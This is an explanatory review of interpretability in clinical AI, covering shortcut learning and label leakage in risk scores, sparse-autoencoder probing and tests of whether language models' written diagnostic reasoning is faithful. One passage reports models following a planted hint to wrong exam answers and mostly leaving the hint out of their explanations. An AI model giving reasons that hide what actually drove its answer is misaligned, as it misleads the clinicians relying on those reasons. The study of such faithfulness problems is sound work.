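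Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up one curve per finding and ten terms for pairs of findings, and its AUC of 0.857 was slightly higher than that of any opaque model they tried on the same data. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. A readable model can show a surprising association but doesn't explain it. The way patients are selected can also reverse a finding's effect, as it did for age in a hospital simulated by Carriero and colleagues. A reviewer who finds an illness that seems protective therefore has to investigate how those patients reached the dataset and what treatment they received.

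Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which needs to predict deaths under usual care, but must be repaired before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The repair is partly guesswork. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as neutral, which probably still understates the risk. Changing the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk relies on an expert's estimate, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. In an opaque model, deleting the asthma field may not remove the rule, because correlated data such as inhaler prescriptions carry much of the same information.

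### Tests that doctors order because they suspect the disease

The decision to order a test can predict a disease before the result comes back. Doctors test for the tumour phaeochromocytoma by measuring metanephrines, which are breakdown products of adrenaline and related hormones. Suppose, as an invented example, that the records show an order for this test in 95% of patients who turn out to have the tumour and in 1% of other patients with high blood pressure. The order alone multiplies the odds of disease by 95, compared with 6.3 for all three classic symptoms together. If the prevalence is 0.5%, the order raises the probability of disease to about 32%. The doctor who ordered the test gets a high score that mostly reflects their own suspicion. A patient whose doctor hasn't thought of the tumour gets a score of about 0.03%, although this is the patient who most needs an alert.

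The best-documented real case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals installed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis:

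| Predictions included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any order for antibiotics, fluids, lactate or blood cultures | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranked patients no better than chance, and its alerts were right about as often as alerts on randomly chosen patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports similar results at two county emergency departments, where the median warning time was 0 minutes.

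*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that cutting off later predictions also changes which patients and outcomes the test covers. The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 therefore doesn't measure exactly how much of the model's performance came from doctors' suspicions.

Epic's second version shows that developers can largely avoid the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The AUC was 0.82–0.92, and fell only to 0.80–0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so clinicians need to know which version their hospital runs, which an explanation of a single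 score might not reveal.

The result can also depend on which order counts as the first sign of suspicion. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, another sepsis model kept its AUC when the analysis stopped at the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but its AUC fell to 0.75 when the analysis stopped at the first lactate order. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing such a sign in advance, testing the model only on predictions made before it, and repeating the test with other plausible signs. Removing orders from the inputs isn't enough, because a worried doctor also has nurses measure vital signs more often. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models using only administrative data and the care team's activity performed almost as well as published models that used the full record.

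### Codes, file numbers and other shortcuts

Leakage means that a model was trained or tested on information that would not yet exist when it calculates a patient's risk score. Diagnostic billing codes are a common source, since hospitals finalise them only after the patient leaves. An order from a doctor who suspects an illness is different because it is already available when the model calculates the score.

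Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions from a Boston hospital's database. The best model had an AUC of 0.976, higher than published models with access to much more of the record. The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. A faithful explanation would list these codes, and a clinician would find them medically sensible, yet the model could not have produced the score in time to help anyone. Ramadan and colleagues also examined 92 published models that predicted an outcome during a hospital stay from two versions of this database. Of these, 37 (40.2%) used codes from the same stay, although the database's documentation warns against it.

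Leakage can make a weak model look useful. *LeakBench* (2026) gives an example in which a model also received information from after the time of prediction. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes how many cases a model finds and how many of its alarms are right, rose from 0.242 to 0.444.

To check for leakage, a reviewer can compare the time each input entered the record system with the time of the score. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the system stored the information, because other dates can mislead. For example, a diagnosis code may carry a flag showing that the condition was present on admission, but coders add this flag afterwards.

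Sometimes the inputs contain the definition of the diagnosis. *Label leakage unmasked* examines autism screening models that predict a label from a patient's questionnaire answers, when a rule has already derived that label from the same answers. Such a model reconstructs the rule and reveals nothing new about autism. The same could happen with atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome. If developers label everyone with the three defining findings as a case and also use those findings as inputs, the model can score perfectly, and a test of all combinations will show the expected triad. But the model will not help find patients whose disease doctors have not yet recognised.

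Other shortcuts come from how the dataset was assembled. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) describes part of a public mammography collection in which records with the same diagnosis are grouped in long runs. Three consecutive tenths of the file contain no malignant cases, while 98% to 100% of the cases in the last two tenths are malignant. A program given only a record's position can predict the diagnosis almost perfectly. A model that receives identifiers along with the image could learn this order, though a model that receives only the image can't read the file number.

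Hospital and referral codes can have the same effect. If the cases came from a specialist centre and the controls from general hospitals, anything that identifies the centre will predict the disease. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* adds that codes for emergency patients may cover only the presenting complaint, while those for inpatients may include long-standing illnesses. A model could therefore also learn the type of admission from the codes. A simple check is to train a second model on only the suspect fields, such as the hospital, the scanner and the file number. If it predicts the diagnosis well, the main model can probably use the same shortcut.

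A heat map can sometimes reveal that a model relied on the wrong part of a scan. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research hub, shows a brain-tumour model that classified a scan correctly but relied on the eyeball. Developers now often remove the eyes and skull from such images before training.

### Missing values that the software reads as normal

When a value is missing, developers often replace it with a normal one. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever prepared the data entered 0 for normal rates. Most patients also had 0 for blood urea, a test of kidney function, and the model had learned to predict a lower risk of death when the urea test was missing. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to doctors not ordering the test for patients who seem healthy.

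In *Preserving Informative Presence*, Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial score that warns of deterioration on hospital wards. The score replaces a missing value with the patient's last measurement or, if there is none, with a normal value. Among 6,039 hospital stays in South Korea, over 80% of patients who remained stable had no lactate measurement, compared with 7% of those who died, had a cardiac arrest or moved unexpectedly to intensive care. They also trained two experimental models. The first used only age and five vital signs and had an AUC of 0.831. The second also used whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, and had an AUC of 0.849.

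Replacing missing test results with normal values gave this score an AUC of 0.918, compared with about 0.88 and 0.83 for two statistical ways of estimating them. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the score, but the finding is plausible because patients whose doctors see no need for a test are usually well. The substitution fails when a test is missing for another reason, such as a small clinic having no laboratory or a doctor not thinking of a rare disease. The software then counts the missing test as evidence against the disease it would have helped detect.

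Asking the clinician for a missing value is safer than treating it as normal. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) compares ways of completing standard clinical risk scores. When 10% of the values were missing, treating them as normal gave the right result in 96.4% of cases, and asking for them gave it in 99.9%. When half were missing, treating them as normal was right in 82.4% of cases and asking was right in 99.4%. With half missing, asking for every missing value took an average of 3.3 questions per patient, but a method that works with upper and lower bounds needed 2.2 for the same accuracy.

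Developers can also choose substitutes for missing values more carefully. The score in *Prediction of risk of death in severely injured patients* treats a missing value as normal unless the patient's other data suggest otherwise. Its developers checked their substitutes on patients for whom they had both the actual value and the other data.

If a reviewer gets the same score with lactate missing as with normal lactate, an explanation may list "normal lactate" as a reason for a low score even though nobody measured it. A model that treats "missing" as a separate value is vulnerable to what *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) calls missingness shift, a change in the pattern of missing values between development and use. If a hospital begins measuring lactate in every patient, the presence of a result no longer indicates that a doctor was worried.

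### Which patterns are most likely when cases are few

Nobody seems to have counted how often each of these patterns occurs in models of rare diseases, but some should become more likely as the number of cases falls. The first is coincidence. Suppose a training set has 20 cases and 1,000 irrelevant codes, each carried by 1% of patients. By chance, about 17 of the codes will appear in at least two of the cases, which makes them look at least ten times as common in people with the disease. With 2,000 cases, practically none would look that much more common. Even in the Boston data, where 8,417 patients died in hospital, several rare codes had very large weights. Transient loss of vision multiplied the odds of death by 96, and the confidence interval for the effect of brain death on those odds ran from 13 to 948.

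Referral shortcuts are also a particular danger with rare diseases, because developers often have to collect cases from one or two specialist centres. Tests ordered on suspicion are another, since doctors seldom order the specific test for a rare disease unless they already suspect it. Retraining on different samples of patients can expose coincidences, but it will not expose a referral shortcut if every sample comes from the same centre. Developers need cases from elsewhere to find out whether the model depends on that centre. The asthma pattern probably matters more for models that predict death or deterioration than for those that predict a diagnosis, because treatment changes patients' outcomes but usually not which disease they had.

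### Contributions and causes

When a sepsis alert lists low blood pressure as its main contributing finding, the explanation shows only that the model used the low pressure. CHAI points out that a clinician may naturally conclude that sepsis caused the drop. Bleeding or a blood-pressure drug could also have caused it, and the contribution could be the same in each case. The contribution also doesn't show what treatment would do. A drug that raises the pressure might lower the score while the infection continues.

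Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model of hospital readmission on 195,901 patients and examined one patient whose predicted risk of returning within 30 days was 93%. The six largest contributions to that prediction came from three drugs for cancer chemotherapy, two steroids and a drug for nausea. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds of readmission, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7. Stopping the drugs would remove these contributions but could make the patient much worse. Caruana and colleagues interpret the drugs as a sign of aggressive treatment for a cancer that may not be responding. They stress that the model is not causal and that human experts have to make such inferences.

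No explanation method can show whether treating a finding helps patients. Even methods that identify findings that cause the model's output describe only the model. To estimate a treatment's effect, researchers need a trial or another study designed for that purpose.

### Looking inside the model

The checks so far use only the model's inputs, outputs and records. Researchers also try to read a neural network's internal state directly. As the network processes a patient's data, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret because, according to *Glyph* (2026), a single number typically mixes several unrelated clinical concepts, so nobody can label it "headache" or "fluid in the lungs".

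A probe is a small additional model trained to predict a chosen concept from the network's activations. If a probe can predict from them whether a patient has palpitations, the network has kept that information, but it may not use it for the score. To test whether the score depends on a concept, a method called TCAV finds the direction in which the activations differ between examples with and without the concept, and measures how the score responds to a small step in that direction. A small step can miss an effect that depends on a combination of concepts. In the invented triad model, for example, a little more evidence of headache doesn't change the score of a patient without the other two symptoms.

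A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of named concepts, then calculates the risk score from that list alone. If the model wrongly estimates that a patient has palpitations, the clinician can correct the value and get a new score. The developers have to choose the concepts in advance and usually need training examples labelled with each one, which are hard to get for a disease with few patients. The model can also miss an unusual sign because nobody put it on the list.

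Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without a list. For each patient or image, the method does the following:

1. It converts the network's activations into a much longer list of candidate features.
2. It sets nearly all of them to zero, for example by keeping only the K largest.
3. It tries to reconstruct the original activations from the few that remain.

During training, the autoencoder adjusts its features to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something distinct. A person or a language model then names each feature based on the examples that activate it.

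The results on medical images are promising but indirect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found that ten features recovered 87.8% of the full activations' performance on later tasks. A separate language model, rather than doctors, judged whether the features matched single concepts. The missing 12% could matter for rare diseases, because a feature that is useful in one image in 10,000 barely reduces the average error that an autoencoder is trained to minimise.

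*MedSAE* (2025) applied the method to MedCLIP, a model that links chest X-rays with text, and used the medical language model MedGemma to name the features. The best-scoring name, with a detection accuracy of 0.82, combines fluid in the lungs, trapped air and air under the skin rather than describing a single concept. The researchers say that medical experts still need to validate the features, and that studying several layers might reveal interactions between them. Like an additive explanation, a list of active features doesn't show how the features act together.

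The output can also be too long to read. *PSF-Med* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features to investigate why a version of MedGemma changes its answer when someone rewords the question. About 77 features were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a 30-token question would produce more than 2,000 activations. Developers can search these for the source of a fault, but a clinician can't during a consultation.

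In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried to translate a network's internal numbers into rules that clinicians can read. They trained networks on six datasets, found rules in the internal numbers, identified the original measurements that most influenced those numbers, and fitted a small decision tree to the measurements. For heart disease, the average of sensitivity and specificity fell from 0.985 for the internal rules to 0.717 for the translated ones. In a diabetes survey, it rose from 0.549 to 0.758. A faithful translation would flag the same patients, so the average would not change in either direction. The translated rules may be useful, but they are new rules and don't describe what the network does.

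The only rare disease in that study, with 184 samples, was adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disorder that damages the nervous system and adrenal glands. Rules taken directly from the blood measurements scored 0.986 for this disease, and the translated rules scored 0.862. The gap is uncertain because the test set had only about 37 samples and the two averages cover slightly different groups, but it gives no reason to prefer the more complicated method when data are scarce.

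No published case seems to show a clinician using probes, sparse features or translated rules of this kind to make a decision about a patient. For now they are research tools that might help developers find shortcuts in the model, which they can then confirm by testing it on suitable patients.

### What clinicians need to know about the model

Clinicians don't need most of a model's internal details, but they do need the facts that would change how they interpret a score. A weight in a readable model can be one of those facts. It is useful for a doctor to know that asthma lowers the score, but not to know the value of one of the billions of weights in a language model.

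A clinician who uses the score needs to know:

- the inputs, including any orders, treatments or billing codes, and when each becomes available
- what the software does with a missing value, and whether the screen distinguishes it from a measured one
- learned associations that conflict with medical knowledge or reflect past care, and how the developers dealt with them
- known failures, including the hospitals, patient groups and stages of care in which the model did badly

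Only developers and technical auditors need:

- the individual weights of an opaque model
- the number, size and type of its layers
- its activations and the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from them

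## Reading the written reasoning of language-model diagnostic systems

A language model can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences with references, which clinicians can read far more easily than a list of contributions. But the model generates these sentences the same way as the rest of its output, so they may not describe what determined the diagnosis. A clinician therefore has to separately check the sources, the medical argument, and whether the stated reasons led to the ranking of diagnoses.

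### How DeepRare reaches a diagnosis

DeepRare is a diagnostic system for rare diseases from a team led by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*, a paper in *Nature*, describe a central language model that directs more than 40 specialised tools and combines their results. For each patient, the system works roughly as follows:

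1. The clinician enters free text, terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), genetic test results or a mixture of these. The system extracts the findings from any free text.
2. If there are genetic results, some of the tools pick out the variants most likely to explain the findings.
3. Other tools search the medical literature, medical databases and a collection of 67,795 solved cases.
4. The central model combines what the tools return and ranks the possible diseases.
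5. It writes an account of its reasoning, with links to sources.

BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) points out that this design needs little training and that developers can update its knowledge as new disease genes are discovered.

The solved cases have a large effect on the ranking. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepRare's results on LIRICAL, a public set of 370 test cases. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 39.5% of the test cases when it could not look up solved cases, and in 51.6% to 56.0% when it could. So for perhaps one patient in seven, the correct disease came first only because of the lookup. A written account that mentioned only textbook symptoms would leave out the deciding evidence for such a patient. A clinician should be able to see which earlier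 cases the system retrieved and judge how similar they are to the patient.

### DeepRare's accuracy

In tests that used only HPO terms, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in an average of 57.18% of cases, 23.79 percentage points ahead of the next best method. On 168 cases that also included genetic data, it did so in 69.1% (about 116 cases), compared with 55.9% (about 94) for Exomiser, an established tool for rare diseases. LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* adds that DeepRare outperformed experienced clinicians, but it gives no figures. The comparison with Exomiser is firmer evidence, because a comparison with clinicians depends heavily on which clinicians took part and whether they could look things up.

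Results vary widely around the averages. In the meta-analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, DeepRare's results on seven public datasets range from 29% on one drawn from hospital records to 73% on another with 624 cases of only 74 diseases. Disease rarity doesn't fully explain the range, because DeepRare scored 70% and 56% on two datasets whose diseases are about equally rare. None of the studies in the meta-analysis tested a system prospectively on patients, and no outside group had replicated any of the results.

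A newer system was much less accurate on difficult patients. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues built liteOdyssey, in which a language model follows a written diagnostic procedure and consults medical databases. It ranked the correct disease first in 59.3% of 1,243 public test cases. They then tried an adapted version on 515 patients from the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network, whose diseases had remained unidentified after a standard workup. These patients are closer than the public cases to the ones a clinician would want help with. The adapted version ranked the correct disease first in 20.4% of them, compared with 16.7% for the same language model without the procedure or the databases.

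### Why another study found language models less accurate

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) reported in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* that Exomiser clearly beat all seven language models they tested. Their paper came out in the same month as the DeepRare paper, but the two studies compared different things.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Reese and colleagues |
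|---|---|---|
| System tested | A language model with more than 40 tools | Seven language models without tools |
| Cases | Nine datasets covering 2,919 diseases | 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases |
| Input | Free text or HPO terms, with genetic data in some tests | Age, sex and a list of HPO terms, with no genetic data |
| Correct disease ranked first | 57.18% on average from HPO terms, 69.1% with genetic data | 23.6% for the best model |
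| Exomiser's result | 55.9% with genetic data | 35.5% without genetic data |

The liteOdyssey results suggest that newer language models working from memory don't do much better than o1-preview, the best language model in the second study, which dates from September 2024. On 873 cases from the same public collection, the Phenopacket Store, the much newer GPT-5.4 ranked the correct disease first in 22.9% of cases when it worked from memory, and in 59.6% with the written procedure and the databases. For very rare diseases, access to outside knowledge seems to matter more than the age of the model. The 59.6% doesn't prove that liteOdyssey beats Exomiser, because the two studies used different samples of the collection and scored the answers differently.

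Exomiser's accuracy depends just as much on its input. With genome or exome data, it ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 solved cases from Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, so the 35.5% figure does not apply to a hospital that sequences its patients. The list of HPO terms may also have favoured Exomiser, which was built for that format, while the language models received the same terms in a template, without the original case descriptions.

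Scoring is also difficult because language models name diseases in free text. In an earlier study, two scorers agreed on only 66% of the scores they gave in 80 published cases. Reese and colleagues avoided this problem by using software to match each answer to a standard catalogue of diseases, and they accepted a general disease name when the true diagnosis was one of its subtypes. However, several of them belong to the Monarch Initiative, the research consortium that produced Exomiser. In both studies, the researchers' own tool performed better, so a hospital would learn more from an independent group that ran both tools on its own patients.

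### What the 95.4% measures

The abstract of the DeepRare paper reports that expert review "achieved 95.4% agreement on its reasoning chains". Two other publications describe this figure more narrowly. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) calls it "physician-rated reference accuracy". A news article, *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases*, says the raters assessed whether each cited reference was reliable and directly relevant to the diagnostic conclusion. A review, *AI agents in clinical practice*, gives a different figure, 95.2% agreement on 50 cases.

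The narrower reading is more convincing because it comes with a description of what the raters did, whereas the abstract only states the result. On that reading, about 95% of the references were reliable and relevant to the diagnosis, which is useful to a clinician who wants to read further. This doesn't show that each reference supports the sentence it accompanies. A good review of a disease is relevant to the diagnosis even if the system has misreported what the review says about headache.

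If the specialists had agreed with 95.4% of the reasoning itself, the figure would show that DeepRare's arguments usually look medically sound to experts. That would be a stronger result, but it still wouldn't show that those arguments produced the ranking. The raters would have read the finished text, which can be convincing even when something else produced the ranking.

References still need some checking even when most are accurate. If each reference has a 95.4% chance of being good and errors occur independently, the chance that all ten references in an account are good is about 62%. The errors are probably not independent, though. According to Ahmed and colleagues, DeepRare's developers named two recurring failures: plausible web addresses that don't exist, and irrelevant references that the system collected for an incorrect diagnosis. Bad references may therefore cluster in cases where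 the diagnosis is wrong, so a run of irrelevant references would be a warning sign to a clinician who opens them.

### Supported, sound and faithful

Suppose a system ranks phaeochromocytoma first and writes that "episodic sweating is a classic symptom of this tumour", with a reference. A clinician can look up the reference to check whether the source exists and supports the sentence. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether the argument is medically sound, and might object that panic attacks explain the same symptoms. To find out whether the sweating affected the ranking, someone has to change the input and run the system again.

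A written account can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. If the referral letter in this example ended with "?phaeochromocytoma", the system might have ranked the tumour first because of that word alone. Its sentences about sweating could still be true, well referenced and persuasive. An account can also faithfully report a bad reason, such as the chest drain in the collapsed-lung models. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) likewise argues that a checklist of correct and complete statements cannot measure faithfulness, because it covers what the model wrote and not why it gave the answer.

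### Tracing each claim to a source

Ahmed and colleagues concentrate on the sources. They wrote 36 scenarios about three pairs of nerve and muscle diseases that doctors can confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy, and checked every PubMed number that language models cited. (PubMed is the main index of medical papers, and each entry has a unique number.) Without a request for references, none of four models gave a relevant number. When the prompt demanded one for every claim, the best of three models, Claude Opus 4.6, cited 577 different papers:

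- 15.3% were relevant
- 78.9% were real papers from unrelated fields
- 5.9% didn't exist

A clinician who checked only that the number led to a real paper would have accepted 94% of these references. The software searched the papers' titles for disease terms, so it may have missed some relevant papers with general titles, but that could hardly explain most of the failures.

Their remedy is a knowledge graph, a database of short linked statements. One statement might be that boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lose the ability to walk at about 9 to 13 years of age. Language models extracted most of the statements from PubMed abstracts, and each extracted statement keeps the abstract's PubMed number and a supporting quotation. Grades from gold to bronze show how many sources or extraction models agree on a statement. When a clinician asks a question, the software retrieves the relevant statements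 and passes them to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer and includes the PubMed numbers.

All 203 references in the resulting answers were relevant. Three neurologists, who didn't know which system had produced each answer, rated these answers 0.67 to 1.65 points higher for verifiability on a five-point scale than answers from GPT-4.1 alone. This matters because an ordinary answer contained about 28 clinical claims, which Ahmed and colleagues estimate would take 70 minutes to check by hand. They also found that other language models can't do this checking unaided. Three models rated the unreferenced answers 4.34 out of 5 for verifiability, and lowered this to 1.38 only after receiving a report on which references were real.

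The evidence that the sources support the claims is weaker. In a sample of 200 claims, the cited abstract directly supported 53%, contradicted 1% and did neither for the rest. The paper's abstract reports this as "99% claim-support agreement", which counts every claim that the source didn't contradict. GPT-4.1 made these judgments and had also written the answers. Only 37% of claims carried a reference in the text, and 89% of the retrieved statements had the lowest grade, meaning that one model had extracted them from one source.

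The comparison with plain documents also gives limited support to Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that references require the graph's structure. GPT-4.1 gave no verifiable references when it received passages from much the same sources, but they had supplied the passages without PubMed numbers, so it had none to copy. A fairer test would include the PubMed number with each passage.

One experiment in the paper was designed to test safety but also bears on faithfulness. The researchers planted 15 false statements among the evidence that GPT-4.1 received. The model gave the correct answer in 12 cases, mixed the true and false versions in one, and repeated the falsehood in two. One repeated falsehood was that corticosteroids, a standard treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, are harmful in that disease. The 12 correct answers are reassuring for patients, but in those cases the model relied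 on its training instead of the evidence it received, so a record of that evidence would not explain the answer. The approach makes sources much easier to find, but it does not establish whether they determine what the model writes.

The study covers six diseases and neurologists from one hospital. It doesn't compare the system directly with DeepRare, which outputs a ranked list of diseases. DeepRare runs a new search for each query, so its references for the same patient can change between sessions. References drawn from a stored graph are more repeatable.

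### Tests of whether the stated reasons drive the answer

Researchers have tested faithfulness by asking a language model for an answer with reasons, then removing one of those reasons from the question and asking again. If the answer changes, they count that reason as having mattered.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. When the researchers blanked out the part of a question that corresponded to a reasoning step, the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

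Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models, with 150 questions from the same collection. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The figure was 19.2% for symptoms, the lowest of the categories they report, and 31.8% for anatomy. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of their cited concepts, so a second model that agrees with the diagnosis doesn't necessarily confirm the reasons for it.

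If a model uses several findings that can substitute for each other, removing one changes nothing, so these low percentages don't prove that the other reasons were invented. The same problem affects what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox, their finding that removing a cited concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of correct ones. They suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that correct answers tend to have plenty of evidence behind them, while wrong answers are often close calls that any edit can change.

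Some of the changes may also be noise. Bolla and colleagues had another model reword each question without altering its medical content, and this changed the answer in 10% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. The average was about 22%, almost the same as for removing a cited concept. The two aren't strictly comparable, because rewording alters the whole question and a removal alters only part of it, but for three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a cited concept did. A hospital that runs this kind of test should first measure how often the answer changes when nothing relevant has changed.

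Planted hints give clearer evidence, because the researchers know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, the models still chose it in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations for these questions, but ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A clinician who read those explanations would have found medical reasons for an answer that mostly came from the hint. A suspected diagnosis in a referral letter could have the same effect, so it is worth running the system both with and without the letter.

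One suspected influence, making option B the correct answer to every worked example, didn't make the models more likely to choose B in the next question. Afolabi and colleagues also summarise two tests from 2025. In the first, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and every model's accuracy dropped substantially, which suggests that the models had partly relied on recognising familiar answers. In the second, MedOmni-45°, which used seven kinds of hint, no model combined high accuracy with resistance to misleading hints and openness about using them.

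*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. This is compatible with the results on hints, since explanations that improve predictions on average can still omit the decisive influence in a particular case, which is what a clinician treating one patient needs to know.

All these medical tests used exam questions with a short list of options. DeepRare chooses among thousands of diseases and looks up evidence as it works, so its stated reasons could be either more or less faithful than those of the tested models. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* notes that nobody has yet built such testing into a standard assessment of free-text reasoning about patients over time.

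The written procedure in liteOdyssey offers a partial alternative. It has eight phases, anyone can read it, and clinicians revised it after reviewing the system's mistakes on 50 cases. The system also logs every database search and intermediate ranking, so a reviewer can see when a disease moved up the list. This is better evidence than an account written at the end. But the procedure consists of instructions to an opaque model, and the log doesn't show why the model changed the ranking at a given step.

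### An invented case: three symptoms that count only together

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, receive the record of a patient with high blood pressure, headache, sweating and palpitations. Both rank phaeochromocytoma first and give the same explanation, which states in separate sentences that headache, sweating and palpitations are recognised symptoms of the tumour. Each sentence cites a genuine reference that supports it. A clinician would reasonably conclude that each symptom is separate evidence for the diagnosis.

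The reviewer then edits the record, runs both systems again and notes where the tumour comes in the list.

| Symptoms in the record (invented) | Tumour's rank in system A | Tumour's rank in system B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Any two | 3 | 30 |
| Any one | 8 | 30 |
| None | 30 | 30 |

The account describes system A fairly well, because each additional symptom moves the tumour up the list. System B, like the triad model, responds only to all three symptoms together, and a reader can't tell this from the text. If the headache turns out to be migraine, system A still lists the tumour third, where a clinician would probably notice it, but system B drops it to 30th, which is further down than most clinicians would read.

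A test that records only whether the top diagnosis changes can't distinguish the two systems. In both, removing any one symptom moves the tumour out of first place, so all three symptoms count as reasons that mattered and both accounts get a perfect score. The audit of five smaller language models showed how much a test of single removals can miss, so the reviewer has to record the tumour's rank, or its score if the system gives one, for every combination of symptoms.

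A language model's output can vary between identical runs, so the reviewer should run each version several times and compare typical ranks. A patient's notes may mention a symptom in several places, and an edit that misses one will make the symptom look unimportant. In a system that searches for evidence, removing headache also changes what the search finds. Running the edited record with a new search, and again with the original search results, shows whether the rank depends on the retrieved documents or on the model's reading of the symptoms.

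Comparing the new accounts with the new ranks is more useful than asking system B whether it relied on the combination, because its answer would be more text that needs the same test. If its written reasons still list sweating and palpitations as strong evidence for the tumour after the tumour has dropped to 30th place, they don't match its ranking.

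## Showing scores and explanations to clinicians

An explanation can change how accurately clinicians diagnose, how often they follow wrong advice, how confident they feel and how much they like a tool. These effects don't always occur together, so researchers have to measure each one. The most useful experiments give clinicians the same predictions with and without an explanation, and include some wrong predictions. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, recommends comparing the two conditions and recording error detection, time and workload as well as opinions.

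### A facial-analysis tool for genetic syndromes

The experiment closest to rare-disease diagnosis tested medical geneticists, who often recognise a syndrome partly from a child's face. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) showed 31 geneticists 18 photographs, three for each of five syndromes (including Kabuki, Noonan and Williams) and three of unaffected children. They chose the photographs so that their neural network classified two in every three correctly.

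The geneticists first diagnosed each photograph without help and rated their confidence. They then saw it again with the network's probability for each diagnosis and could change their answer. For 13 of the 31, the second view also included a heat map and a chart of how much the eyes, nose and mouth had contributed.

| Average change after seeing the network's output | Probabilities only (18 geneticists) | Probabilities and explanations (13 geneticists) |
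|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |
| Correct answers when the network was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Correct answers when the network was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Correct answers, easier photographs | +13.6 points | +14.4 points |
| Correct answers, harder photographs | −2.3 points | −8.3 points |
| Confidence when the network was right (scale of −2 to +2) | +0.30 | +0.41 |
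| Confidence when the network was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The explanations made no clear difference to accuracy. When the network was wrong, geneticists in both groups lost about one correct answer for every five photographs, even though they had already committed to a diagnosis. At these rates, the network would do more good than harm only if it were right on at least about 53% of photographs without explanations, or about 58% with them. The groups are too small for that difference to mean much.

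Sümer and colleagues suggest that explanations made participants more critical of wrong predictions, because their confidence fell further than that of participants who saw no explanations. But accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both groups, so the extra doubt didn't lead to more correct diagnoses. It could still be useful in a clinic, where a doubtful geneticist can order a test. In the experiment, participants had to answer from the photograph alone.

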